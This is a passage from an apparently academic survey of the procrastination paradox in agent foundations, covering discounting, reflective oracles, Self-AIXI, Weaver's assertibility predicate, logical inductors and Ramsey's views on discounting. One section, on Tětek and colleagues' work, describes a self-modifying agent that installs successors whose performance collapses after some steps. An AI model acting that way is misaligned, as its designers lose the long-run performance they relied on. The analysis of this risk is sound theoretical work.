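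The time between picks is the effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which only a chosen fraction of the remaining discount weight is left. For a fraction of 1%, the horizon is 44 steps if γ is 0.9, 459 if it is 0.99, and 4,603 if it is 0.999. The agent lowers the fraction over time, so it follows each new plan for longer than the last.

The effective horizon grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and without discounting it doesn't exist. An agent facing the undiscounted button problem might pick an environment in which someone else will press the button, and then wait. The method sets no time for it to reconsider, whereas an agent with an effective horizon reconsiders after a definite number of steps.

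The meaning of ε also changes with γ. These results measure value on a scale where receiving the highest possible reward at every future step counts as 1, so a single reward of 1 received now counts as 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99 and pressing the button brings a single reward, never pressing is within 0.01 of the best response. The theorem also covers smaller values of ε, but it doesn't bound how long the agents will take to reach them.

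### Known and unknown games

The 2016 paper treated the case of a known repeated game as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but it neither constructed the required set of strategies nor proved that the set met the theorem's conditions. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor do both in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They also correct the claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

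In a known repeated game, the players therefore don't need Thompson sampling. They come close to an equilibrium by playing best responses to their beliefs, even in Matching Pennies, where an equilibrium requires them to choose at random. A Bayesian player never gains by randomising, but when two actions have exactly the same value, the oracle may choose between them at random.

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extend the oracle to handle unknown games. Their version works with any finite number of actions and can describe players and games together. A player doesn't need to know at the start whether it has opponents or how many. They use a limit-computable oracle to prove their main result, that some limit-computable strategies approach an ε-Nash equilibrium in every computable game, including games that are one endless sequence of moves instead of a repeated round.

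These results don't contradict earlier theorems that had seemed to rule them out. John Nachbar showed that several natural requirements on a set of strategies conflict. One is that for every random strategy, the set contains a deterministic one whose actions the random strategy would always take with at least some minimum probability. The strategies that use the oracle don't meet this requirement. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails after small random changes to the payoffs, because exact ties between actions then almost never occur. Their argument needs payoffs that can be any real number, including numbers no program could describe. The oracle can also create exact ties through the way it treats programs that don't halt.

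All the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor find this requirement hard to justify for real agents, but more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, or perhaps for members of a common culture.

The proof again cuts off planning at a step T, which requires the weight on later steps to be small. The learning part doesn't need this condition. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which Meulemans and colleagues also use, implies that an agent with a grain of truth eventually predicts the whole infinite future almost correctly, given the actions it actually takes. Without discounting, the proof fails at the step from good predictions to a strategy that a program with the oracle can follow.

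### An agent that learns what it will do

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, chooses each action by working out the best plan for the whole future and assuming that it will carry out that plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI that instead learns to predict its own behaviour. It gives a probability to each policy it might be following and updates these probabilities as it sees its own actions. At each step, it estimates how much discounted reward it would get from taking each possible action now and then behaving as it predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

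Each choice is at least as good as what the agent predicted it would do, so its behaviour tends to improve on its self-model. The self-model then learns to predict the improved behaviour, which makes the next comparison more accurate. Catt and colleagues compared rough approximations of the two agents in five simulated environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

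They prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, under some assumptions. Let L be the largest expected amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one, from some time onwards. The proof limits L as follows:

1. Once the self-model is accurate, the agent could gain at most a small amount β by choosing a better action now and otherwise behaving as usual.
2. The rest of the shortfall comes from later steps, so it counts for a factor γ less.
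3. The best action may lead to situations that the agent rarely visits and handles badly. The proof assumes that the expected shortfall after the worst action in this respect is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent really takes.
4. So L is at most β + γ(1 + α)L, which gives L ≤ β/(1 − γ(1 + α)).

As the agent learns about itself, β shrinks to zero, and L does too.

If α is 0, this is the bound on accumulated errors from the previous section, with β as the error at each step. Otherwise, the argument works only if γ(1 + α) is below 1. If α is 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 18β when γ is 0.9 and 400β when γ is 0.95, but the proof gives no bound when γ is 0.96. As γ approaches 1, the permitted α shrinks to zero, so the agent has to perform almost as well in unfamiliar situations as in the ones it usually meets.

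Catt and colleagues call an agent that meets the condition on α "sensible off-policy". They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except in some exotic cases, but this remains unproved. They also assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible, which is another grain of truth. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor show that a reflective oracle can supply a set of policies with this property, and Meulemans and colleagues reach a similar result.

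### What self-prediction does to the button

Self-AIXI relies on its later choices without proving anything about them, but only as far as its beliefs about its own behaviour allow. A small example without discounting shows how this could help with the button.

Suppose the agent gives a 99% chance to the policy "press at the next step" and a 1% chance to "always wait". Waiting is worth 0.99 and pressing is worth 1, so the agent presses at once. If the machine connected to the button is under repair and pressing now is worth only 0.5, the agent waits, then presses when the repair is done. It couldn't keep expecting a press that never came, because each further wait would lower the probability of the policies that predicted a press and raise the probability of "always wait".

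This works because the agent considers only two policies and can calculate the chance of a later press exactly. If it considers every policy that a program can compute with the oracle, it can find a lower bound on that chance by looking further and further ahead, but in general it can't find an upper bound unless it uses discounting. The proof that the agent's own policy is among those it considers fails without an upper bound.

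An agent can also choose badly because it doubts its own future choices. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that wants to move to another island. It is an excellent swimmer but isn't sure it would choose to swim once in the water. Suppose staying is worth 0.9, crossing is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself a 20% chance of choosing to sink, jumping in is worth only 0.8, so it stays. Because it stays, it never sees itself swim and has no reason to revise its estimate.

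This is a probabilistic relative of the Löbian obstacle. The agent can't approve a good plan because it doesn't trust its successor to carry it out, even though that successor is itself. Wyeth argues that the condition on α hides this problem because it amounts to assuming that the agent will swim if it jumps, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### How much self-trust is enough

Wyeth's post studies self-reflective AIXI, a close relative of Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI has one model of itself and another of its environment, while self-reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle and a single model for the whole sequence of its actions and observations. It also chooses only its present action and predicts the rest.

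Wyeth gives an example in which predicting its own actions helps an agent. A robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it doesn't carry out such plans, so it can stay out.

To deal with the island, Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour. In the proposed theorem, the environment is deterministic, and the agent's beliefs give a weight of at least 1 − δ to the truth about that environment and its own policy. For any ε > 0, a small enough δ would then bring the agent within ε of the best possible value.

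The argument uses a finite effective horizon, a step T after which the remaining discount weights add up to less than ε. Self-doubt can cause a loss of up to δ at each step before T, so the main estimate has an error of ε + Tδ. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, T is about 460, and δ has to be below about 0.00002 to keep Tδ under 0.01. If γ is 0.999, δ has to be ten times smaller.

As γ approaches 1, the agent would have to be almost certain of its predictions about itself. But in the undiscounted button problem, the agent starts procrastinating because it is completely certain that a successor will press the button.

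Even for a fixed γ, the theorem is unproved. Wyeth later noted that the proof is broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it would not normally take, but the proof replaces these estimates with the best possible values. Wyeth suggests that a special kind of oracle might repair the result, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Agents that see themselves in others

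Meulemans and colleagues develop a similar idea for groups of agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole "universes", which include its own behaviour and everything else, so its own actions can be evidence about other agents. For example, if two agents run the same program, we can learn what one would do in a situation by seeing what the other does there.

This changes the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. In a Nash equilibrium, both agents defect. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects mutual cooperation if it cooperates and mutual defection if it defects, so it cooperates.

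Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents have a grain of truth, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", again to within any ε. Each agent's policy is then nearly optimal under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. To supply the grain of truth, the researchers extend the reflective-oracle method to beliefs about universes. They also construct an alternative to the oracle, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor.

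They don't discuss the button, but their agents would have a reason to press it even without discounting. The successor is an exact copy of the agent in the same situation, so a decision to wait is evidence that every successor will wait too. If the agent is certain of this, waiting is worth 0 and pressing is worth 1. The evidence is weaker when the successor's situation differs, for instance because a repair has finished, so this reasoning does not have to prevent useful delays.

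Their general framework does discount, with γ below 1 in the definition of value. Some of the agents plan k steps ahead and use their self-model for everything after that, so the part of the value that depends on the self-model has a weight of γ^k. With ten steps of planning, this weight is about 0.35 if γ is 0.9, 0.90 if γ is 0.99, and 0.99 if γ is 0.999. The closer γ is to 1, the less planning protects such an agent from a mistaken self-model.

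The definition multiplies each immediate reward by 1 − γ to keep values between 0 and 1. If γ were 1, immediate rewards would disappear from the equation, and the value of a situation would equal the expected value of the next situation. Any constant value would satisfy that equation, as with the undiscounted equation for the button.

### A cost of stronger discounting

All these results weaken as γ approaches 1, so a designer might prefer a lower γ. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) describes a risk of choosing one.

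Tětek and colleagues model an agent that chooses both an action and the policy it will use at the next step. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that this freedom does not harm a perfectly rational agent. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. The agent stays within this limit at every step if it can't change its policy, but if it can, the first version may install a successor that falls short by more than ε.

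The first version counts a loss of δ at step t as only γ^(t−1) × δ. It may accept anything that costs up to ε by its own count, so the loss at step t can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1)

This grows exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could lose.

For example, let γ be 0.9, so that the highest possible total is 10, and let ε be 0.01. The agent could choose successors that do everything right for 66 steps and earn nothing after that, because at the start it would value the loss at less than 0.01. If the agent still tolerates losing a thousandth of its highest possible total, the successors have to do everything right for at least 688 steps when γ is 0.99, and for at least 6,905 when γ is 0.999.

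The stronger the discounting, the sooner the agent's performance can collapse. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that a designer who cares only about the discounted total loses very little. The loss matters if the designer cares about the distant future and introduced discounting only to make the problem manageable. Anyone who discounts the button only to prevent procrastination is in this position.

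Other imperfections, such as slightly wrong beliefs about the environment or a discount factor that is too low, cause losses that don't grow over time. If the agent optimises perfectly but is wrong by up to ε about the reward at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. An agent with any of these imperfections still chooses the successor it judges best, so its errors don't build up from one successor to the next.

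The loss from a mistaken reward increases as the discount factor γ approaches 1, while the loss from imperfect choices builds up faster as γ falls. Changing γ can therefore sometimes improve the worst-case guarantee for an agent with both faults, but no value of γ removes both losses. Tětek and colleagues accept discounting because methods for valuing an undiscounted future are not well developed, and they propose studying the undiscounted problem with a finite horizon.

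## Proposals that keep the unbounded goal

Several proposals keep the agent's goal, with no deadline and no discounting, and change how the agent reasons. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox. A successful proposal would therefore let the agent accept successors that reason as it does, while ensuring that the agent or one of its successors presses the button.

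### Assertible instead of true

In the 2014 MIRI interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver, a mathematician, describes an agent that may build a spaceship only if it has proved that the ship won't blow up. The agent writes a program to work out the long proof, and the program reports success. The agent now knows that a proof exists, but Löb's theorem keeps it from concluding that the ship is safe. It has to check every line itself, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

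Letting the agent act on "there is a proof of A" whenever it may act on A would be a simple remedy, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose the agent can prove that the ship is safe if some conjecture is true, and that a proof of safety exists if the conjecture is false. It then knows that either the ship is safe or a proof of its safety exists, but it doesn't know which, so it still can't build the ship.

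Weaver's solution, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, is to add a predicate to arithmetic. A statement is "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The predicate has six axioms:

1. "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
2. "A and B" is assertible exactly when both are.
3. If A(n) is assertible for some number n, then "some number has property A" is assertible.
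4. "Every number has property A" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for each n.
5. If "A implies B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is too.
6. If A, then A is assertible.

Weaver calls the last axiom capture. He leaves out its converse, release, the axiom that if A is assertible, then A. Release would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on release. He also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

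The sentence L, "L is not assertible", shows why release must be dropped. If L held, capture would make it assertible, contradicting L. So L doesn't hold. With release, it would follow that L is not assertible, since anything assertible would hold. But that is L itself, so we would have a contradiction. Without release, the reasoning stops at "L doesn't hold".

One further axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. The system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible, because the axioms are assertible and each later line of a proof follows from assertible lines. It can even prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's second theorem, because without release the system can't go on to prove that it is consistent.

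Weaver then lets an agent act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. This solves the spaceship problem. If safety is either true or provable, it is assertible in both cases, so the agent can build the ship.

The rule is safe if the arithmetic the system starts from is sound. Weaver proves that such a system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, that a false statement is assertible, or that it is assertible that a false statement is assertible, and so on for any finite number of layers. Consistency is not enough, because a system that starts from PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

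### The button with assertibility

Suppose that each agent waits if it can prove "it is assertible that a later agent presses", and otherwise presses. The agent can reason about its successor as follows:

1. If the successor presses, a later agent presses. Applying capture twice, it is assertible that this is assertible.
2. If the successor waits, it has proved that a later press is assertible. Everything provable is assertible, so it is again assertible that a later press is assertible.

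In both cases the agent gets a proof with two layers of assertibility, but it needs one with a single layer. No other proof can justify waiting either. All the agents run the same program in the same situation, so if one waited, they all would, and "a later agent presses" would be false. That statement is arithmetical, because the agents' choices depend only on proof searches, so Weaver's theorem would then rule out a proof that it is assertible. The first agent therefore presses.

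It also can't use this argument to accept a copy of itself for any other purpose. In the interview with MIRI, Weaver describes a chain in which the first agent accepts nine layers, its successor accepts eight, and so on, which is the same countdown as in T7. An agent that accepted any finite number of layers would do no better, because it would know that its successor's proof had some number of layers but would have no particular number for its own.

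To get an endless chain, Weaver introduces numbers κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, each larger than the next by one. The first agent requires κ1 layers, the second κ2, and so on. All the agents use the same formal system, and each can approve the next. But because the sequence never ends, κ1 must be larger than every ordinary number. Weaver's safety theorem covers only ordinary numbers of layers, so it doesn't apply to what these agents accept.

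Weaver's proof that the first agent may activate the second depends only on the second having met its own requirement, which it may do by activating a third. Every agent can therefore justify leaving the button to the next, and none has to press it. The theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, which Yudkowsky wrote up, does not apply directly, because these theories prove one another's theorems assertible rather than true, but the argument for endless delay still works. Weaver raises the same worry in the interview, calling it the "procrastination problem", and says he prefers parametric polymorphism among the available approaches.

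*Waterfall Truth Predicates* instead tries an endless series of truth predicates, where each applies only to sentences that use later ones. The post tests the series with Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences that each say all the later ones are false. The theory proves every sentence false, but if they are all false, each one is true. A reply shows that a slightly changed version is consistent if ZFC is, but the theory is still unsound. Yablo's paradox resembles the button problem. If the rule is that each agent presses exactly when no later agent will, no pattern of presses can satisfy it. If no agent pressed, the rule would require every agent to press. If one agent pressed, no later agent could press, but then the rule would require the next agent to press.

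### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Other logicians describe an agent directly by what it knows and believes. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's theorem holds for an agent's beliefs under four conditions:

- The agent can consider self-referential sentences, such as "if I believe this sentence, then A".
- If it believes A and believes "A implies B", it believes B.
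- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A. This is positive introspection.

In the usual logics of belief, the agent also never believes a contradiction. This is inconsistent with Löb's theorem. The logic proves that the agent doesn't believe 0 = 1, so it proves "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1.

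Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with a weaker rule, so an agent that believes the ship is safe can no longer infer that it believes this. Under the weaker rule, an agent that believes A doesn't also believe that it fails to know A. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger rule that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because that rule would bring positive introspection back.

In this logic, an agent can believe "if I believe A, then A" without believing A, which Löb's theorem would forbid. The axioms don't imply this trust, but they allow it. Ahrenbach doesn't discuss successors, so we have to add them to test the logic. Suppose all the agents share the same beliefs and trust them, and each waits exactly when it believes a later agent will press. An agent believes that its successor will either press or believe that a later agent will. It trusts its successor's belief, so it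 believes that a later agent will press, and it waits, as does every other agent.

This argument doesn't use positive introspection, so removing that rule doesn't stop the delay. Removing it also hides a warning sign, because an agent that believes the button will be pressed later can no longer infer that its successor shares this belief and will wait.

Knowledge causes a worse problem, because Ahrenbach keeps the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know the sentence, which proves the sentence. But the agent knows every theorem, so it must know this one too, which is a contradiction. Logicians call this the knower paradox. It doesn't depend on positive introspection, so Ahrenbach's rules for knowledge remain inconsistent for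 agents that can state such sentences.

Andrew Critch instead uses a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only for proofs up to some length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to DupocBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet and their search limit is high enough, each finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the other's conclusion true. In the button problem, an agent that finds a proof of a later press waits, so if every agent finds one, no one presses the button and all their conclusions are false.

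### A reasoner that learns to trust itself

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists the theorems of some theory. The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

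Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist, and that these inductors learn patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. If an efficient program can write out an endless list of theorems, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep making a profit by buying underpriced shares in the theorems and waiting for the proofs.

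A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Let f(n) be a day after day n, such as day 2n, and let A_n be the nth statement in a list that an efficient program can write out. Choose a threshold p, such as 0.9. Let I be a number that is 0 if the inductor's probability for A_n on day f(n) is at most p, then rises steadily to 1 as that probability rises slightly above p. Let I·A_n be I if A_n is true and 0 if it is false. Writing E_n for the inductor's expectation on day n, the self-trust theorem is:

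E_n(I·A_n) ≥ p × E_n(I), apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows

If the inductor expects I to be 0.5 and p is 0.9, it must expect I·A_n to be at least about 0.45. Roughly speaking, if the inductor learned that it would later give A_n a probability above 0.9, it would now give A_n at least about 0.9. The rise of I must be gradual because A_n could be the sentence "the inductor's probability for A_n on day f(n) is below 0.9". If the inductor learned for certain that this probability would be above 0.9, it should conclude that A_n was false.

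*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on the method, also shows that the inductor's present probabilities approach its expectation of its later probabilities. Philosophers call a similar requirement on ordinary probabilities Reflection. Zollman (2025) argues in *Reflection introspection and book* that a dispute over the betting arguments for Reflection depends on whether agents that are unsure of their own probabilities are known to act on them reliably.

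The self-trust theorem gives no guarantee for any particular day, since the error only has to disappear in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also stress that a logical inductor is not an algorithm for making decisions. To test it on the button, we have to add a rule for acting. Suppose that on day n the agent waits if the inductor gives a probability of at least 0.99 to "the agent presses on some day after n", and otherwise presses. The agent may press on more than one day. We can then show that from some day on it always waits:

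1. Suppose the agent pressed on infinitely many days. Then "the agent presses on some day after n" would be true for every n.
2. Each of these statements would also be provable, by running the agent's program until the next press.
3. An efficient program can write out the statements, so the inductor's probability for the nth one on day n would approach 1.
4. From some day on, the probability would stay above 0.99 and the agent would never press, which contradicts the first step.

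The agent may press the button on some early days, before the inductor has learned the pattern. But if the button first becomes available late enough, the agent never presses it, yet stays at least 99% sure that it will.

Another theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues shows what is wrong with this belief. If the programs in a list never halt, then for any computable function g, the inductor's probability that the nth program halts within g(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. A program that searches for the agent's next press is an example. The inductor's probability of a press within 1,000 days, or within 2^n days, therefore approaches 0, while its probability that a press will eventually come stays close to 1.

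### Successors that might fail

In one planning model from the Alignment Forum discussions, the agent doesn't always choose the best action. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the action's expected utility and a larger α makes better actions more likely. If pressing the button and waiting have the same expected utility, the agent does each half the time. The proposed answer to the paradox is that the agent will at some point do better to press than to wait, because a successor always has some chance of not pressing.

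If a failure is final, each wait carries a small risk that nobody ever presses the button, which lowers the value of waiting just as a discount factor would. The agent therefore prefers to press now, although its goal still gives pressing the button the same value at every date.

The agent's reason to press the button soon comes from its successors' unreliability, so the designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor. But that reason gets weaker as the agent builds more reliable successors.

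If a failure only postpones the press, waiting costs nothing. Let V be the value of waiting, and let q be the chance that the next agent presses. If it doesn't, the situation is the same as before, so:

V = q + (1 − q)V

For any q above 0, the only solution is V = 1. Pressing and waiting are then equally good, so in the planning model each agent presses with probability 1/2. An agent almost certainly presses the button eventually, after one wait on average, but only because the agents choose at random.

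Random choice is much less helpful for safety goals. Suppose the agent at the dam has a utility of 1 if there is never a flood and 0 otherwise. At every step there is at least some fixed chance that it opens the wrong gate, so a flood is certain eventually. An agent that knows this expects a utility of 0 whatever it does now, so it rates careful and careless actions equally and chooses between them at random.

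The agent in this model also doesn't need to trust its successor. It works out the value of leaving a choice to its successor by doing all of the successor's calculations in advance, which it couldn't do for a successor more capable than itself.

### Asking for a date

The agents that wait forever all believe that the button will eventually be pressed, but they cannot say when. In Weaver's system, "the agent presses at some step" can be assertible even if "the agent presses at step n" is not assertible for any n, because axiom 3 works in only one direction. A natural remedy is to let an agent wait only if it can name a step by which the button will be pressed.

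The agent must write the date as an ordinary number. If it could use any description, it could write "the step at which somebody first presses", and the requirement would add nothing. Counting from the present doesn't help either, because every agent in the chain could give the same number of steps from now.

Suppose the first agent names step 10 as its deadline and needs to know that a successor will press the button by then. If each successor may set a new deadline, the agent at step 1 could choose step 11, the next could choose step 12, and so on, so the first agent can't prove that anyone will press by step 10. If no successor may set a later deadline than its predecessor did, the agent at step 10 has to press if no one has already. The number of steps left falls from 10 to 0, so the agents have a finite horizon again.

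The first agent can choose this horizon after seeing the task. A comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests the same for any well-founded order.

A named date also makes it easier for agents to trust their successors. If a finite calculation can settle what each agent does, it can settle whether anyone presses the button by step 10. A consistent theory that can carry out this calculation can't prove a false answer, so the agents can use Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories, in which each theory proves the next one consistent. They can leave the button to a successor until step 10, and because the date applies only to this task, they can still approve successors for safety goals forever.

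Agents may still put off the work for as long as they can. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study agents that must together perform a costly action a certain number of times within a fixed number of steps. They find that a rational agent tends to delay its share of the work.

Requiring a date does more harm when nobody can predict how long a useful delay will take. Suppose pressing is worth 0.5 while the machine is under repair and 1 afterwards, and the repair has a 1/2 chance of finishing at each step. The repair will almost certainly finish eventually, but not by any guaranteed date. An agent that has to prove the repair will be done by some date can't wait at all, so it gets 0.5. An agent that plans to press when the repair is done, or after ten steps at the latest, has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of pressing too early and can expect about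 0.9995. A later deadline would always be slightly better, so the agent has to accept some loss whichever deadline it chooses.

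## Whether the undiscounted problem needs a solution

Every proposal that keeps the goal unbounded gives something up, so it is fair to ask whether this version of the problem needs a solution. A reader raised a similar question when Taylor posted her version of the button problem, which uses reflective oracles. The reader doubted that endless deferral could happen in real life and asked for a finite example where it leads to bad actions. Similar paradoxes arise in other problems where an agent can wait indefinitely, so the trouble might come from infinity rather than from trust. The reader thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite problems, since so many methods of reasoning fail on them.

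One comment in the discussion, crediting Fallenstein and Soares's paper *Vingean Reflection*, replies that even in the infinite case, people see at once that the agent must press the button now. The comment argues that a theory that misses this has not captured how people reason about infinite situations, and that it should capture this before anyone relies on an artificial agent's reasoning.

### Buck-passing in a finite world

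If the world has a last step and the agents know when it comes, one of them will press the button by then. But an agent acts on its model of the world, and the model may have no last step even if the world does. Suppose a machine will break down on day 1,000, but its designers left breakdowns out of its model. Each day until then, the machine concludes that it can wait, so nobody presses the button.

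The designers could add a last day to the model, but they may not know which day to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes a similar difficulty for a planner who decides how much a nation should save. If she looks only T years ahead, she still has to decide what to leave behind in case the world goes on. That requires judging what happens after T, so the cut-off doesn't simplify her problem.

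Buck-passing can do harm even in a single step. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* considers an agent that sees an exact copy of itself take some action. The copy takes only actions it can prove safe, so the agent might save time by copying the action without proving it safe again. A commenter objected that a reliable predictor could then tell the agent that it was about to take a certain action. The agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it, so the prediction would come true whatever the action was, even though nobody had checked that it was safe. The post's author responded by requiring that the copy had made the decision on its own, or at least that the chain of copies was well-founded.

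This example lacks a base case, as the button does, but doesn't involve an endless future. It meets the request for a finite setting, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to solve the endless version too.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defend theoretical work of this general kind with an example from chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves and replies. No machine can build that tree, but practical chess programs depend on the idea.

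An agent with an endless future might be an idealisation like a chess program with unlimited search, though the comparison is imperfect. Searching further usually brings a chess program closer to ideal play, but if an agent waits as long as its deadline allows, a later deadline brings it closer to never pressing the button.

### Which infinite problems an agent should get right

The sceptic is right that some infinite problems have no best answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, attributed to the mathematician David Gale, in which an endless series of generations has to share one cake that never goes stale. Each extra bite adds less to a generation's well-being than the one before, so we can improve any uneven division by moving some cake from a generation with more to one with less. The only even division gives everyone nothing, which is the worst outcome. No plan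 is best, so failing to find one isn't a flaw in a method. The improving button, which gives a larger reward the later the agent presses it, is the same kind of problem.

The original button problem has a best plan, which is to press the button now. An agent that waits forever therefore fails because of its own mistake, not because of a flaw in the problem.

Still, the fact that people see the answer at once is weaker evidence than it seems. The answer is obvious because the agent's situation never changes, so whatever makes it wait today will make it wait tomorrow. If the agent could read the number of each step, "press at step 7" would be just as good a plan. People would see that the agent has to settle on some step, but they wouldn't learn from this when one agent may trust another. Taylor, replying to the sceptic, placed the difficulty in this question of trust. Designs that press the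 button exist, but they lack the trust in successors that made an endless sequence of agents attractive.

Fallenstein and Soares draw a more modest lesson in their 2014 paper, that people should be wary of plausible reasoning until they have seen a formal version that provably works. This is good advice even if no agent ever has an endless future. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, similarly attributes endless delay to trusting one's future self without reason.

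Such trust can also cost an agent something immediately. An agent that is certain someone will press the button later will pay 0.9 now for a ticket that pays 1 when the button is pressed. It loses the 0.9 today, however long the world lasts.

### Whether later dates may count for less

If a designer may assume discounting, the original problem goes away. Taylor thought we might want a utility function on which late actions have little effect, but she wasn't sure. She asked whether there is any time t such that a wonderful civilisation that lasted t steps and then died would be almost as good as one that never ended.

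Discounting commits us to saying that the undiscounted problem needs a solution. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) gives an example in which well-being loses half its weight every hundred years. At that rate, if every year were equally good, a civilisation that ended after 665 years would be worth 99% as much as one that went on forever.

Someone could also answer yes without discounting. Suppose the value of a history depends only on how many good years it contains, not on when they occur. A thousand good years are worth 0.5, two thousand are worth 0.75, and the value approaches 1 as the number grows. A long civilisation is then almost as good as an endless one. But if pressing the button starts a civilisation that never ends, the result is worth 1 no matter when the agent presses it, so waiting again doesn't reduce the value. To prevent endless delay, the agent has to prefer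 an earlier start as well as a longer civilisation.

Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, called discounting of this kind "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued that the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, and that a utilitarian must care about later generations as much as the present one. He made an exception for uncertainty, since we are less sure how our actions will affect later people, or even whether those people will exist.

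An earlier private talk by Ramsey seems to conflict with this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023). The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate for public decisions in the paper. An agent's designer faces the same distinction, because people who care less about their own distant future don't necessarily want an agent to care less about other people's.

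Many economists favour discounting, partly because investment is productive. Later generations gain more from what the present generation saves than the present generation gives up, so weighting all generations equally can require very large sacrifices from the first ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a simple economy in which capital earns 5% a year. Under one common assumption about well-being, a discount rate of 3% a year leads to saving 40% of output, and a rate of 0.1% leads to saving 98%. As the rate approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, at which point every generation would save all its output for the next and consume nothing.

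The economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded that nobody should settle on a discount rate of zero before working out its consequences. But those consequences also depend on how much planners care about equality between generations. With the stronger concern for equality that William Cline assumed in his work on climate change, the same economy saves 67% without discounting.

This is mainly a disagreement about values, and proofs about trust can't settle it. But even if Sidgwick and Ramsey are right, an agent need not be indifferent to delay. Ramsey assumed that well-being has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and summed the shortfall from that limit over time. Suppose that pressing the button brings a benefit of 1 at that step and every later one, and that 1 is the limit. Pressing at step n then has a total shortfall of n, and never pressing has an infinite shortfall. The best plan is therefore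 to press at once, even though all dates have equal weight.

Agents could also trust one another more easily about such a goal. If a successor proves that the total shortfall will be at most 3 and this is false, the total will exceed 3 after a finite number of steps. The original paradox therefore requires both equal treatment of dates and a goal for which a late press is worth as much as an early one. Most useful tasks are not like that. If pressing the button cures a disease, for example, each day of delay means another day of illness.

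### The price of treating all dates alike

Equal treatment also conflicts with other reasonable requirements. Koopmans and, after him, Peter Diamond studied rules that assign a value to every endless history. Three requirements are attractive:

- Equal treatment: exchanging what happens at two dates makes no difference to the value.
- Monotonicity: if one date gets better and none gets worse, the value goes up.
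- Continuity: histories that differ only slightly have values that are close together.

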